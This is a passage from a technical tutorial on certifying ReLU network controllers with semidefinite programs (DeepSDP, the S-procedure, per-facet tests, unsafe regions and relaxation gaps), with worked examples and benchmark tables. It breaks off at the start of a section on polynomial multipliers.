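A different description of the same region makes the inequality provable. The four constraints amount to u ≥ 1 and v ≥ 1, which also imply (u − 1)(v − 1) ≥ 0, and

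uv − 1 = (u − 1)(v − 1) + (u − 1) + (v − 1).

All three terms are non-negative, so multipliers of 1 prove the inequality. Whether the S-procedure succeeds therefore depends on how one writes the constraints, not only on the region they describe. This is why redundant constraints, such as those on pairs of neurons, can help.

In some special cases with several constraints, the test can prove every true inequality. If all the functions are linear and some point satisfies every constraint, the Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist. Pólik and Terlaky add the case where every function is a weighted sum of squares, without products of different variables. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (2026) proves a further result under special conditions on the target and the matrix of constraint coefficients. No such result can cover all ReLU networks, because the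 test can fail to prove a true inequality even for a single neuron.

### The matrix inequality for a network

To add the constraints together, DeepSDP first writes them all in terms of one vector, which holds the input, the outputs of all hidden layers and a final 1:

ξ = (x, h₁, …, hₗ, 1).

The pre-activations do not need their own entries, because each is a weighted sum of entries of ξ. Let z stand for all the pre-activations and h for all the hidden neurons' outputs. Three matrices, built from the weights and biases, extract the quantities that the constraints involve:

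E_in ξ = (x, 1), E_mid ξ = (z, h, 1) and E_out ξ = (x, f(x), 1).

P is the matrix of the weighted input constraints and Q the matrix of the weighted activation constraints. A matrix S describes the target. Each becomes a matrix for ξ:

M_in(P) = E_inᵀ P E_in, M_mid(Q) = E_midᵀ Q E_mid, M_out(S) = E_outᵀ S E_out.

The feasibility test is to find multipliers for which

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

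where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix is negative semidefinite.

For the limit c·f(x) ≤ d, the matrix S has the block rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, c) and (0, cᵀ, −2d). Its quadratic form is

(x, f(x), 1)ᵀ S (x, f(x), 1) = 2(c·f(x) − d).

The factor 2 appears because a symmetric matrix contains c twice. A limit on the next state also requires nonzero entries linking x with the constant. For example, the double integrator's limit −v − f(x) ≤ 1 needs −1 in each entry that links either v or f(x) with the constant, and −2 in the bottom right corner.

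For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a box of inputs between l and u, the whole matrix fits in three block rows. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of the input multipliers, and let Λ, ν and η hold the ReLU multipliers. Without constraints on pairs of neurons, the rows are

(−Γ, W₀ᵀΛ, ½Γ(l + u) − W₀ᵀν),

(ΛW₀, −2Λ, Λb₀ + ν + η + W₁ᵀc),

(½(l + u)ᵀΓ − νᵀW₀, (Λb₀ + ν + η + W₁ᵀc)ᵀ, −lᵀΓu − 2ν·b₀ + 2(c·b₁ − d)).

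The block −Γ comes from the input box, −2Λ from the ReLU equalities, and W₀ᵀΛ from the weights that connect the inputs to the neurons. The limit d appears only in the bottom right corner. If a negative semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the rest of that row must also be zero, so an input can have a zero multiplier only if the rest of its row is zero. The proof therefore generally needs the limits on every input that influences the output.

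Each additional hidden layer adds a block row of the same kind. In their tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues use a separate matrix Qₖ for each layer and add the resulting terms. This version has fewer unknowns, but it omits the constraints on pairs of neurons in different layers, which tightened the bounds in the DeepSDP experiments. For the small double-integrator network without clipping, the full version has 152 multipliers: two for the input box, 45 for the 15 neurons and 105 for the pairs of neurons.

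### Why a feasible test is a proof

Take any input x in X, run the network on it, and enter the values it computes in ξ. Four facts then hold.

| Fact | What guarantees it |
|---|---|
| ξᵀM_in(P)ξ ≥ 0 | x lies in X, and the multipliers on the input constraints have the right signs |
| ξᵀM_mid(Q)ξ ≥ 0 | The neurons satisfy their quadratic constraints, and the multipliers on those constraints have the right signs |
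| ξᵀM_out(S)ξ = 2(c·f(x) − d) | S encodes the limit, and E_out contains the weights of the output layer |
| ξᵀ(M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S))ξ ≤ 0 | The solver has found multipliers that make the matrix negative semidefinite |

Together they give

2(c·f(x) − d) ≤ −ξᵀM_in(P)ξ − ξᵀM_mid(Q)ξ ≤ 0,

and therefore c·f(x) ≤ d. Since x was an arbitrary point of X, the limit holds for the whole input set. The proof says nothing about inputs outside X, where the input constraints may fail.

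Only the last fact depends on the solver. Anyone can recheck it from the multipliers, but this takes some care because solvers return approximate numbers. The other facts depend on the person who sets up the test. With a wrong weight in E_mid, an invalid constraint or a multiplier with the wrong sign, the matrix can be negative semidefinite even though the test proves nothing about the network.

The matrix inequality is stronger than the proof needs. It requires a condition to hold for every vector of the right length, including vectors that the network never produces, so it can fail even when the limit holds.

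### One neuron by hand

Take a single neuron, y = max(0, x), with inputs between −1 and 1. The claim is y ≤ 1, so c = 1 and d = 1, and the target is 2(y − 1). The interval gives the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, and the ReLU satisfies y(x − y) = 0. With multipliers 1 and 2, the sum is

2(y − 1) + (1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) = −(x − y)² − (y − 1)².

The right side is never positive, so y ≤ 1 for every x in the interval.

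For the vector ξ = (x, y, 1), the three parts of the matrix are:

- M_in, with rows (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for 1 − x².
- M_mid, with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), for 2y(x − y).
- M_out, with rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −2), for 2(y − 1).

Their sum has the rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Multiplying it by the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) gives 0, −1 and −3 times those vectors, respectively, so these numbers are its eigenvalues. The sum is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, so it is negative semidefinite.

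The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1), which is the vector ξ for the input x = 1, where the neuron's output reaches the limit. An input at which the output reaches the limit always gives such an eigenvector, because the target is zero there and the non-negative terms that add up to it must each be zero. Every constraint with a non-zero multiplier therefore holds with equality at that input, as 1 − x² ≥ 0 does at x = 1.

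The proof uses only the sector bound y(x − y) ≥ 0 with a positive multiplier, so it also holds for any other activation function in the sector from 0 to 1. For tanh, it gives the same limit of 1, although tanh reaches only 0.76 on this interval.

### A fixed limit or the smallest provable one

If d is a fixed number, such as the maximum torque of a motor, the test gives a yes-or-no answer. Fazlyab and colleagues also treat d as an unknown and minimise it subject to the same matrix inequality. The problem is still a semidefinite program (SDP) because d enters the matrix linearly. The minimum d is the smallest upper bound on c·f(x) that these constraints can prove.

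Raising d lowers only the corner entry, so multipliers that prove one limit also prove every higher one. A single minimisation therefore determines which limits are provable, except perhaps a limit exactly equal to the minimum. In the example with the fixed reading of 3, the provable limits come arbitrarily close to 3 but never reach it. In the single-neuron example, the multipliers do prove the minimum limit of 1, and no smaller limit is provable because the input x = 1 would violate it.

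The smallest provable bound also shows the margin relative to the limit. If the limit is 10 and the bound is 6, the designer could tighten the limit or allow a larger input set. If the bound is 10.1, a slightly better description of the network might be enough to certify the constraint. Evaluating the network at any allowed input gives a lower bound on the true maximum, which therefore lies between that value and the provable bound.

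Fazlyab and colleagues compared the provable bound with the exact maximum on 100 random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one hidden layer. The exact maximum averaged 1.07, and the provable bound averaged 1.12. On a network with these values, a limit of 1.1 would hold, but the test would fail to certify it.

### When no multipliers exist

An infeasible test means that the chosen constraints cannot prove the limit by the S-procedure. It does not show whether the network respects the limit. Take the single neuron again, first with the false claim y ≤ 0.9 on the interval from −1 to 1. The test is infeasible because x = 1 is a counterexample. Now take the true claim y ≤ 1 on the interval from −5 to 1. With the interval constraint and the exact ReLU description, but no precomputed bounds on y, the test is infeasible again. The smallest provable bound is 1.125, which follows from

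2(y − 1.125) + ¼(x + 5)(1 − x) + y(x − y) = −(x/2 − y + 1)².

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) proves that the smallest provable bound for a single ReLU neuron is exact if the midpoint of its pre-activation interval is not negative. The theorem covers the interval from −1 to 1, whose midpoint is 0, but not the interval from −5 to 1, whose midpoint is −2.

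After an infeasible test, the natural first step is to look for an input that violates the limit. The tutorial by Fazlyab and colleagues describes a search by projected gradient steps, which repeatedly moves x a short distance in the direction in which c·f(x) rises fastest and returns it to X if it has left the set. This search can get stuck. For the false claim y ≤ 0.9, a search from x = 0.5 reaches x = 1 and finds the violation, but one from x = −0.5 never moves because the neuron is off and its gradient is zero. Trying several starting points makes finding a violation more likely.

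If no violation turns up, one can tighten the constraints. On the interval from −5 to 1, interval arithmetic shows that y lies between 0 and 1. The resulting constraint, y(1 − y) ≥ 0, proves the limit that the test missed:

2(y − 1) + 2y(1 − y) = −2(y − 1)².

Interval bounds are exact for one neuron but looser in deeper layers. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses the semidefinite program itself to improve them. The method encloses the outputs of the first hidden layer in a polytope, with one SDP for each facet. Linear programs over this polytope then give tighter ranges for the next layer's pre-activations, and the process repeats through the network. Tighter ranges also show that more neurons are always on or always off, and these no longer need ReLU constraints.

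For smooth activation functions, Khalife and colleagues also look for better quadratic constraints. They fit candidate inequalities to sample points on and around the graph, then verify each one over the whole range of pre-activations. For tanh, they obtained eight constraints and added the value bound. They tested this combined set on random tanh networks of 27 sizes. The usual sector and value bounds gave output intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the combined set did. But on the largest networks, with 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons, the extra constraints increased the average computation time from 17.6 to 378 seconds.

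Products of non-negative quantities also provide constraints, as in the example with uv ≥ 1. *(DNN)^2* (2026) splits each pre-activation into a positive and a negative part and requires the product of any two such parts to be non-negative. It cites earlier experiments in which omitting the non-negativity of products led to relative errors from 10² to 10⁴. Extra constraints do not always help. Multiplying the limits of a box with n inputs in pairs gives 2n² − n inequalities, but Fazlyab and colleagues found in their computations that the n basic ones gave equally tight bounds.

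The remaining option is to split the input set and test each part separately. If every part passes, the limit holds on the whole set. The interval from −5 to 1 can be split at −1. On the left part the neuron is always off, so y = 0, and on the right part the multipliers 1 and 2 prove y ≤ 1. Khalife and colleagues point out that neuron bounds computed for the whole input set remain valid on every part, so the compute-intensive preprocessing needs to run only once.

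If the true maximum is strictly below d, the test always proves the inequality once the input set is split finely enough. As the parts shrink, interval arithmetic gives bounds ever closer to the network's actual outputs, and a test that includes the interval bounds for every neuron can prove anything that follows from those bounds. But the number of parts can become very large. With six inputs, halving each input's range once gives 64 parts, and halving each range three times gives 262,144.

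## Safe regions with several facets

Most safe regions have more than one limit. If the region is a polyhedron with m facets, the output must satisfy cᵢ·f(x) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m. The S-procedure proves one target inequality at a time, so DeepSDP runs the feasibility test once for each facet.

### One test per facet

Each facet has its own target matrix Sᵢ, built from cᵢ and dᵢ. Fazlyab and colleagues also give each facet its own multipliers, collected in Pᵢ and Qᵢ, and require

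M_in(Pᵢ) + M_mid(Qᵢ) + M_out(Sᵢ) ⪯ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

One test on the sum of the m targets would prove only that the limits hold in total, and slack in one limit can offset a violation of another. For example, the limits y₁ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 2 sum to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, which the unsafe output (3, 0) satisfies.

The whole procedure is a short loop:

1. Compute bounds on every neuron's pre-activation over the input set X.
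2. For each facet i, build M_out(Sᵢ) and search for Pᵢ and Qᵢ.
3. If the solver finds them, store them as the certificate for facet i. If not, mark the facet as undecided.
4. If every facet has a certificate, the region is certified. Otherwise, search for counterexamples on the undecided facets, or tighten the constraints and repeat step 2 for those facets only.

Step 1 runs once, because the bounds do not depend on the facet. The tests in step 2 can run in parallel because, as Azuma and colleagues point out, each half-space depends only on its own c and d. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) splits a polytopic safe set into separate optimisation programs in the same way.

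One undecided facet leaves the whole region uncertified. Suppose a motor's torque must stay between −1 and 1, and only the test for the upper limit succeeds. The torque is then provably at most 1, but the tests do not rule out −100. The certificates for the other facets still prove that the output stays in the larger polyhedron obtained by dropping the undecided facet's constraint.

### Two neurons and three facets

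Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two outputs:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The safe region is y₁ ≤ 2, y₂ ≤ 2 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5. For the first facet, a weight of 1 on both box constraints and on the first neuron's ReLU equality gives

2(y₁ − 2) + (1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²) + y₁(x₁ + x₂ − y₁)
= −½(x₁ + x₂ − y₁)² − ½(y₁ − 2)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

The right side is never positive, so y₁ ≤ 2. The proof for y₂ is the same with −x₂ in place of x₂ and the second neuron in place of the first.

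The third facet needs different weights: √2 on both ReLU equalities, 1 + √2/2 on 1 − x₁², and √2/2 on 1 − x₂². Then

2(y₁ + y₂ − 1 − √2) + (1 + √2/2)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/2)(1 − x₂²) + √2·y₁(x₁ + x₂ − y₁) + √2·y₂(x₁ − x₂ − y₂)
= −(x₁ − 1)² − (√2/2)(y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − √2)² − (√2/2)(y₁ − y₂ − x₂)².

This proves y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The limit is 2.5, so all three facets pass and the region is certified.

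The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2. If both neurons are on, the sum is 2x₁, and if only one is on, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these exceeds 2. The test's bound is higher because the test allows combinations of neuron values that no input produces. If the third limit were 2.2, the network would still satisfy it, but the test would fail to certify the region.

A linear relaxation gives a weaker bound. It replaces each ReLU graph with the triangle between the graph and the chord above it. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the chord has height (z + 2)/2 at pre-activation z. At x = (1, 0) both pre-activations are 1, so the relaxation allows both outputs to be 1.5. The resulting bound of 3 is too high to certify the region. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that treating ReLU neurons one at a time fundamentally limits the precision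 of any convex relaxation.

### Shared multipliers

All facets could also share the same P and Q. This is valid because each matrix inequality still certifies its own facet, and it reduces the number of unknowns. However, multipliers that suit one facet may work poorly for another, and the solver can no longer treat the facets separately.

In the example, one set of weights proves both y₁ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 2, with a weight of 1 on each box constraint and each ReLU equality. No other single set of weights proves both limits, even with the remaining ReLU constraints and the constraint on the pair of neurons. These weights can prove y₁ + y₂ ≤ d only if d is at least 3, because the weighted sum equals 6 − 2d at the vector with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 2.

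| Quantity | Limit | True maximum | Separate multipliers | Shared multipliers | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| y₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| y₁ + y₂ | 2.5 | 2 | 2.414 | 3 | 3 |

This region therefore can't be certified with shared multipliers. The vector that violates the matrix inequality has x₁ = 2, which is outside the box, but the inequality must hold there too. When the third facet has its own multipliers, the sum is not positive at that vector.

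### Enclosing all outputs in a polytope

The same loop can produce a region instead of checking one. With the directions c₁, …, cₘ fixed, the solver minimises each dᵢ. Every output then satisfies all m inequalities, so the polytope they define encloses f(X). *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) uses such polytopes to enclose the next states of each agent in a group.

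The outputs of the two-neuron network fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has area 2. With only the positive and negative axis directions, the best enclosure is a square with area 4. Adding the direction (1, 1) cuts off a corner of the square along the line y₁ + y₂ = 2.414 and reduces the area to 2.74.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, distinguish two sources of excess. Shape mismatch comes from the directions, and better directions reduce it. The square is too large for this reason, even though all four of its bounds are exact. Propagation error comes from the relaxation, which puts the diagonal side at 2.414 instead of 2. Better constraints reduce only the propagation error.

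If the safe region is known, the normals to its facets are the best directions to test. The square, for example, guarantees only that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, which is too loose to certify the limit of 2.5. An enclosing polytope is more useful when the limits are not yet fixed, or when the outputs feed into another calculation, as the states of a closed loop do at every step.

With two outputs, a few directions are enough. Hu and colleagues used eight for the double integrator: position, velocity, their sum and their difference, each with both signs. These are all the nonzero vectors with entries −1, 0 or 1. The same pattern in six dimensions has 728 directions, each needing its own semidefinite program. A box needs only 12, but it can fit badly if the outputs vary together. One remedy is to simulate some trajectories and align the box with the directions in which the samples vary most.

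Entesari and Fazlyab derive the directions from the network's weights. If the input of a layer satisfies Cx ≤ d and the layer computes y = Wx + b with an invertible matrix W, then its output satisfies

CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b.

The rows of CW⁻¹ are exactly the facet directions of the output set. If W has no inverse, the method uses its pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix. The directions are then only a good guess, and a separate search finds the offsets. An exact description would require eliminating variables from the inequalities, and the computation required by standard methods can grow doubly exponentially.

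Bounding one direction at a time is also common outside semidefinite programming. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses the next state in a box by solving a separate mixed-integer linear program for each coordinate, using whole-number variables to represent whether each neuron is on or off.

### An ellipsoid as a single test

An ellipsoid needs only one matrix inequality because it has no facets. For a classifier with n classes, Fazlyab and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the n − 1 facet tests with a single test. They first find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safe polytope and is centred on the network's output for the original image. They then test whether the outputs for all altered images stay inside this ellipsoid.

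The drawback of this saving is that the test fails if any output lies between the ellipsoid and the polytope's facets. In the two-neuron example, no ellipse works, wherever its centre is. It would have to contain the corners (2, 0) and (0, 2) without crossing the lines y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 2, so it would touch those lines at the corners. Any such ellipse that also contains (0, 0) includes a point where y₁ + y₂ is at least 8/3 ≈ 2.67, which is above the limit of 2.5.

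The solver can also choose the ellipsoid, minimising its volume while keeping all outputs inside. The inequality then contains the square of the shape matrix, so it is not linear. The Schur complement converts it into a larger linear matrix inequality. With six outputs, the ellipsoid adds 27 unknowns, 21 for the shape and 6 for the position. Hu and colleagues found that ellipsoids scale better than polytopes in higher dimensions, and used them for the six-dimensional quadrotor.

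### Unsafe polyhedra

Sometimes the polyhedron is a region to avoid, such as an obstacle. The state avoids it by violating at least one of its inequalities. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, place an obstacle in the path of the double integrator, at positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. From the earlier input set, with positions up to 3 and velocities up to 0.25, a command of at most 1 takes the object no further than 3 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3.75. This is short of the obstacle's lower position bound of 4.5, so the other three inequalities do not need to be checked.

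In general, let the unsafe region U consist of the points with aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, k. It is enough to find one half-space that contains U and none of the outputs. Such a half-space can combine several facets. If weights wᵢ ≥ 0 exist such that

w₁(b₁ − a₁·f(x)) + … + wₖ(bₖ − aₖ·f(x)) < 0 for every x in X,

then no output lies in U, because every term would be non-negative there.

The weights become extra multipliers in a single test. Let Tᵢ be the matrix whose quadratic form is 2(bᵢ − aᵢ·f(x)), and let J have a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The test is to find P, Q and non-negative wᵢ for which

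M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + w₁M_out(T₁) + … + wₖM_out(Tₖ) + J ⪯ 0.

If an input in X produced an output in U, all the terms before J would be non-negative, yet their sum would be at most −1, which is impossible. Any other positive number in J would also work, because the solver can scale all the multipliers.

For the two-neuron network, suppose the unsafe region is y₁ ≥ 1.3 and y₂ ≥ 1.3. Checking either inequality alone cannot prove safety, because each output can reach 2. But every unsafe point satisfies y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.6, and the certificate for the third facet proves y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.414. Equal weights on the two unsafe inequalities therefore pass the test.

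Kotha and colleagues use such weights in bound propagation, which carries linear bounds through the layers, to find the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. For a direction c, they compute a lower bound on c·x over all these inputs, and the bounds for several directions enclose them in a polytope. The unsafe inequalities also narrow the ranges of neurons in earlier layers, which improves the bounds on the input. Repeating this cycle reduced the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude on a control benchmark. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) also uses the unsafe region to discard inputs that cannot reach it. If none remain, the network is safe. Otherwise, the search for a counterexample covers only the remaining inputs.

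### When the outputs wrap round the region

A separating half-space may not exist, even if every output is safe. For example, if a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, y₁ = x and y₂ = |x|, the outputs form a V. The unsafe region could be a square inside the V, with y₁ between −0.1 and 0.1 and y₂ between 0.7 and 0.9. The point (0, 0.8) lies in the square, halfway between the outputs (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8). Any half-space that contains this point also contains at least one of the two outputs, so no weights can pass the test.

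Splitting the input set at zero solves the problem. For x ≥ 0, both outputs equal x, and adding two of the unsafe inequalities gives

(0.1 − y₁) + (y₂ − 0.7) = −0.6.

In the square, the left side would be non-negative, so this arm of the V misses the square. The proof for the other arm is the mirror image. Each part of the input set has its own weights, and therefore its own separating line. For any bounded unsafe region that the outputs do not touch, a half-space separates each part's outputs from the region once the parts are small enough.

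Another option is to multiply pairs of unsafe inequalities, as for a polytope of inputs. The separating surface can then be curved. Inside the square, (0.1 − y₁)(0.1 + y₁) + (y₂ − 0.7) is non-negative. Write h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), so that y₂ = h₁ + h₂. With a weight of 2 on each ReLU equality,

(0.1 − x)(0.1 + x) + (h₁ + h₂ − 0.7) + 2h₁(x − h₁) + 2h₂(−x − h₂)
= −(x − h₁ + h₂)² − (h₁ + h₂ − ½)² − 0.44.

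The right side is always negative, so a single test proves that the V avoids the square, without splitting. The parabola y₂ = y₁² + 0.69 separates the two, passing above the V and below the square. Each product needs its own multiplier, so a region with many sides adds many unknowns.

### Unions of safe regions

A specification may also allow several safe regions, such as one for outputs that steer left of an obstacle and another for outputs that steer right. If a single region contains all the outputs, the facet tests for that region are enough. If the regions are separated by gaps and the input set is connected, as a box is, the specification can hold only when all the outputs lie in the same region, because the network is continuous and its outputs cannot jump between regions. Running the network on a single input then shows which region to test.

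Regions that touch or overlap are harder, because some outputs may lie in one region and some in another. For the two-neuron network, suppose an output is safe if y₁ ≤ 1.3 or y₂ ≤ 1.3. Neither half-space contains all the outputs, but their union does, because the test for the unsafe region has already ruled out outputs with both y₁ and y₂ above 1.3.

The same idea works for any union of polyhedra. An output is unsafe if it violates at least one facet of every region, so each choice of one facet per region gives an unsafe polyhedron to rule out. The number of tests grows quickly, from 16 for two rectangles to about 60 million for ten regions with six facets each.

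Splitting the input set often takes less computation, because the outputs from each part need to fit into only one of the regions. In the example, y₁ is at most 1 when x₂ ≤ 0, and y₂ is at most 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, so two parts are enough. In practice, one accepts a part once all the facets of some region pass, and splits the remaining parts further until they pass or a counterexample appears.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, build the whole specification into the network instead. An output satisfies all of several inequalities if the largest of the numbers cᵢ·y − dᵢ is at most zero, and at least one of them if the smallest is. ReLU neurons can compute both, since

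max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

Extra layers can turn any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" into one inequality on one output. Bunel and colleagues check this inequality with a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem until the bounds decide it, so the extra layers do not make the answer less accurate. A semidefinite test could use the same construction, but it would describe the added neurons only by their quadratic constraints, so it can be looser than testing each facet separately.

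## Why a true inequality can fail the test

The relaxation gap is the difference between the smallest bound the test can prove and the true maximum of c·f(x) over the input set. The gap is 0.125 for the single neuron on the interval from −5 to 1, and 0.414 for the sum of the two outputs in the two-neuron network.

### False averages

A true limit can fail the test because passing requires the limit to hold for more than the values the network can produce. Take several points, each a complete list of values for the inputs and neurons, and suppose that every constraint in the test holds on average over these points, though perhaps not at each one. If multipliers pass the test, the weighted sum of the target and constraints is non-positive at every point, and therefore on average. The constraint terms are non-negative on average, so the target cannot be positive on average. No multipliers can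 therefore prove a limit lower than the points' average output, even if the network could never produce any of these points.

In the two-neuron network, where y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), two such points explain the bound of 2.414:

| | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | What the network returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 1 | 1 | 1.707 | 0.707 | (2, 0) |
| Second point | 1 | −1 | 0.707 | 1.707 | (0, 2) |
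| Average | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 | (1, 1) |

Both points break the ReLU rule. For the first neuron, y₁(x₁ + x₂ − y₁) should be zero, but it is 0.5 at the first point and −0.5 at the second. The average is zero, and the test can enforce only the average. The first point also violates y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, since 1.707 is less than 2, but the averages satisfy it, since 1.207 exceeds 1. The same is true of the second neuron with the points swapped. The box constraints and the constraint on the pair of neurons hold at both points, and the chord constraints for pre-activations between −2 and 2 hold on average. Because y₁ + y₂ is 2.414 at both points, no choice of multipliers can prove an upper limit below 2.414.

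The points can even lie outside the input set. For the single neuron on the interval from −5 to 1, the false average that gives the bound of 1.125 combines the points (x, y) = (2.234, 2.117) and (−1.734, 0.133). The first input is above 1, but the interval constraint (x + 5)(1 − x) ≥ 0 still holds on average.

### The moment relaxation and its rank

Finding the worst false average is itself a semidefinite program. For each point, let ξ be the vector of inputs and neuron values, followed by a 1. The matrix ξξᵀ contains every product of two entries of ξ, so each quadratic constraint is a linear condition on ξξᵀ. The average G of these matrices over the points is positive semidefinite, has a 1 in its bottom right corner, and satisfies all the linear conditions.

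Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in that corner and rank r is the average of r matrices of the form ξξᵀ. The moment relaxation maximises the output over all permitted G, so it finds the worst average. It treats each product of neuron values as a separate unknown. In the example, the entry for y₁² is 1.707, while the entry for y₁ is 1.207, whose square is 1.457.

The multiplier search is the dual of this problem. Azuma and colleagues write DeepSDP in this form and show that the two problems have the same optimal value if both have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. The 2018 relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues optimizes over a moment matrix, while DeepSDP searches for multipliers.

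If an optimal G has rank one, it comes from a single point that satisfies every constraint. For a ReLU network whose constraints describe the neurons and the input set exactly, that point is a real run of the network, so the bound is exact and G contains the worst-case input. Conversely, if the bound is exact, the network's worst run gives a rank-one solution. For tanh, a rank-one solution does not guarantee that the bound is exact, because the quadratic constraints also allow points off the tanh curve.

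In the two-neuron example, the optimal G above has rank two, but its last column still gives an input worth trying. This input is the average, (1, 0), where the network's outputs sum to 2, the true maximum. A solver's false solution can therefore help find a counterexample, although it does not always lead to the worst input.

### How the gap grew in DeepSDP's tests

The comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues on random ReLU networks also covered deeper networks and other methods. The ten inputs lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and each value below is an average over 100 networks:

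| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 semidefinite relaxation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's average bound was 24% above the exact value, compared with 34% for the 2018 relaxation. The linear bound was almost four times the exact value. DeepSDP's advantage over the 2018 relaxation grew with depth, from 8% at two layers to 18% at five.

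There are no exact values for deeper networks because the exact solver's running time grew too quickly, so the table ranks the methods at five layers but does not show how much of the 218.8 is gap. Some of the growth may be real, since the outputs of random networks can also grow with depth. Still, a bound that more than quadruples with each layer after the second is unlikely to certify a tight torque limit on a deep controller, unless it grows much more slowly for trained weights than for random ones.

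### Cuts that DeepSDP lacks

DeepSDP was a strong method in 2019, but later relaxations are tighter. Azuma and colleagues note that DeepSDP is less accurate than other verification methods. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (2021), Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by adding linear constraints to a semidefinite relaxation, layer by layer.

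The added constraint, which DeepSDP omits, keeps the output of each undecided neuron at or below the chord above the ReLU graph. On the interval from −5 to 1, the chord has height (x + 5)/6. The false average has x = 0.25 and y = 1.125, but the chord's height there is 0.875. The constraint therefore excludes the false average, and the provable bound drops from 1.125 to the exact value of 1.

DeepSDP constrains pairs of neurons anywhere in the network. The layered relaxation uses a smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers, so it has no entries for products of neurons further apart and cannot constrain them. Neither set of constraints contains the other, so which relaxation is tighter can depend on the network. Both fail to help with the two-neuron example, because at its false average the chord has a height of 1.5, well above the neuron values of 1.207, and the pair constraint already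 holds.

### Cases where the test is exact

For a single ReLU neuron, the size of the gap has a simple formula. Let the pre-activation interval have midpoint m and half-width r. With the interval constraint and the exact ReLU description, but no further bounds, the test proves the exact maximum m + r whenever m ≥ −r/2. For lower midpoints, write k = −m. The best bound is then r²/(4k), which follows from

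2(y − r²/(4k)) + (1/(2k))(r² − (x + k)²) + (2/k)·y(x − y) = −(1/(2k))(x − 2y + k)².

The test is therefore exact when the negative part of the interval is at most three times as long as the positive part. For example, it proves y ≤ 1 on the interval from −3 to 1. The condition m ≥ 0 in the theorem by Azuma and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary.

Their April 2025 paper also treats networks with one hidden layer. They prove exactness for a box of inputs when each neuron has its own input, so the network separates into single neurons. Each neuron must then meet the midpoint condition, because the proof relies on the single-neuron result.

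The paper states that the test is always exact for an ellipsoidal input set, whatever the weights or centre. This cannot be right as stated. An interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid, and on the interval from −3 to −1 the neuron is always off and returns 0, but the formula above gives a bound of 0.125. The proof treats certain coefficients as constants when they depend on the neuron values. In practice, interval arithmetic would identify this neuron as always off, and removing it would close the gap.

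The test gives exact bounds for some ellipsoids. If the inputs of the two-neuron network fill the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 instead of the square, the test proves y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, and the network reaches this value at (1, 0). The disc's single constraint limits both inputs together, so it permits less freedom on average. In the false average for the square, x₁² + x₂² equals 2 at both points, which violates the disc constraint.

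These theorems apply to few real controllers. In the double-integrator network, for instance, every first-layer neuron receives both position and velocity, and there is a second hidden layer. For such networks, one can check exactness after solving, either from the rank of G or by finding an input that reaches the bound.

### Multipliers that are polynomials

So far all the multipliers have been numbers. They can also be sums of squares of polynomials, which are never negative, so a constraint multiplied by one of them is still a valid inequality. At relaxation order 2, the products may have degree up to 4. For the neuron on the interval from −5 to 1, this closes the gap without any precomputed bound on y:

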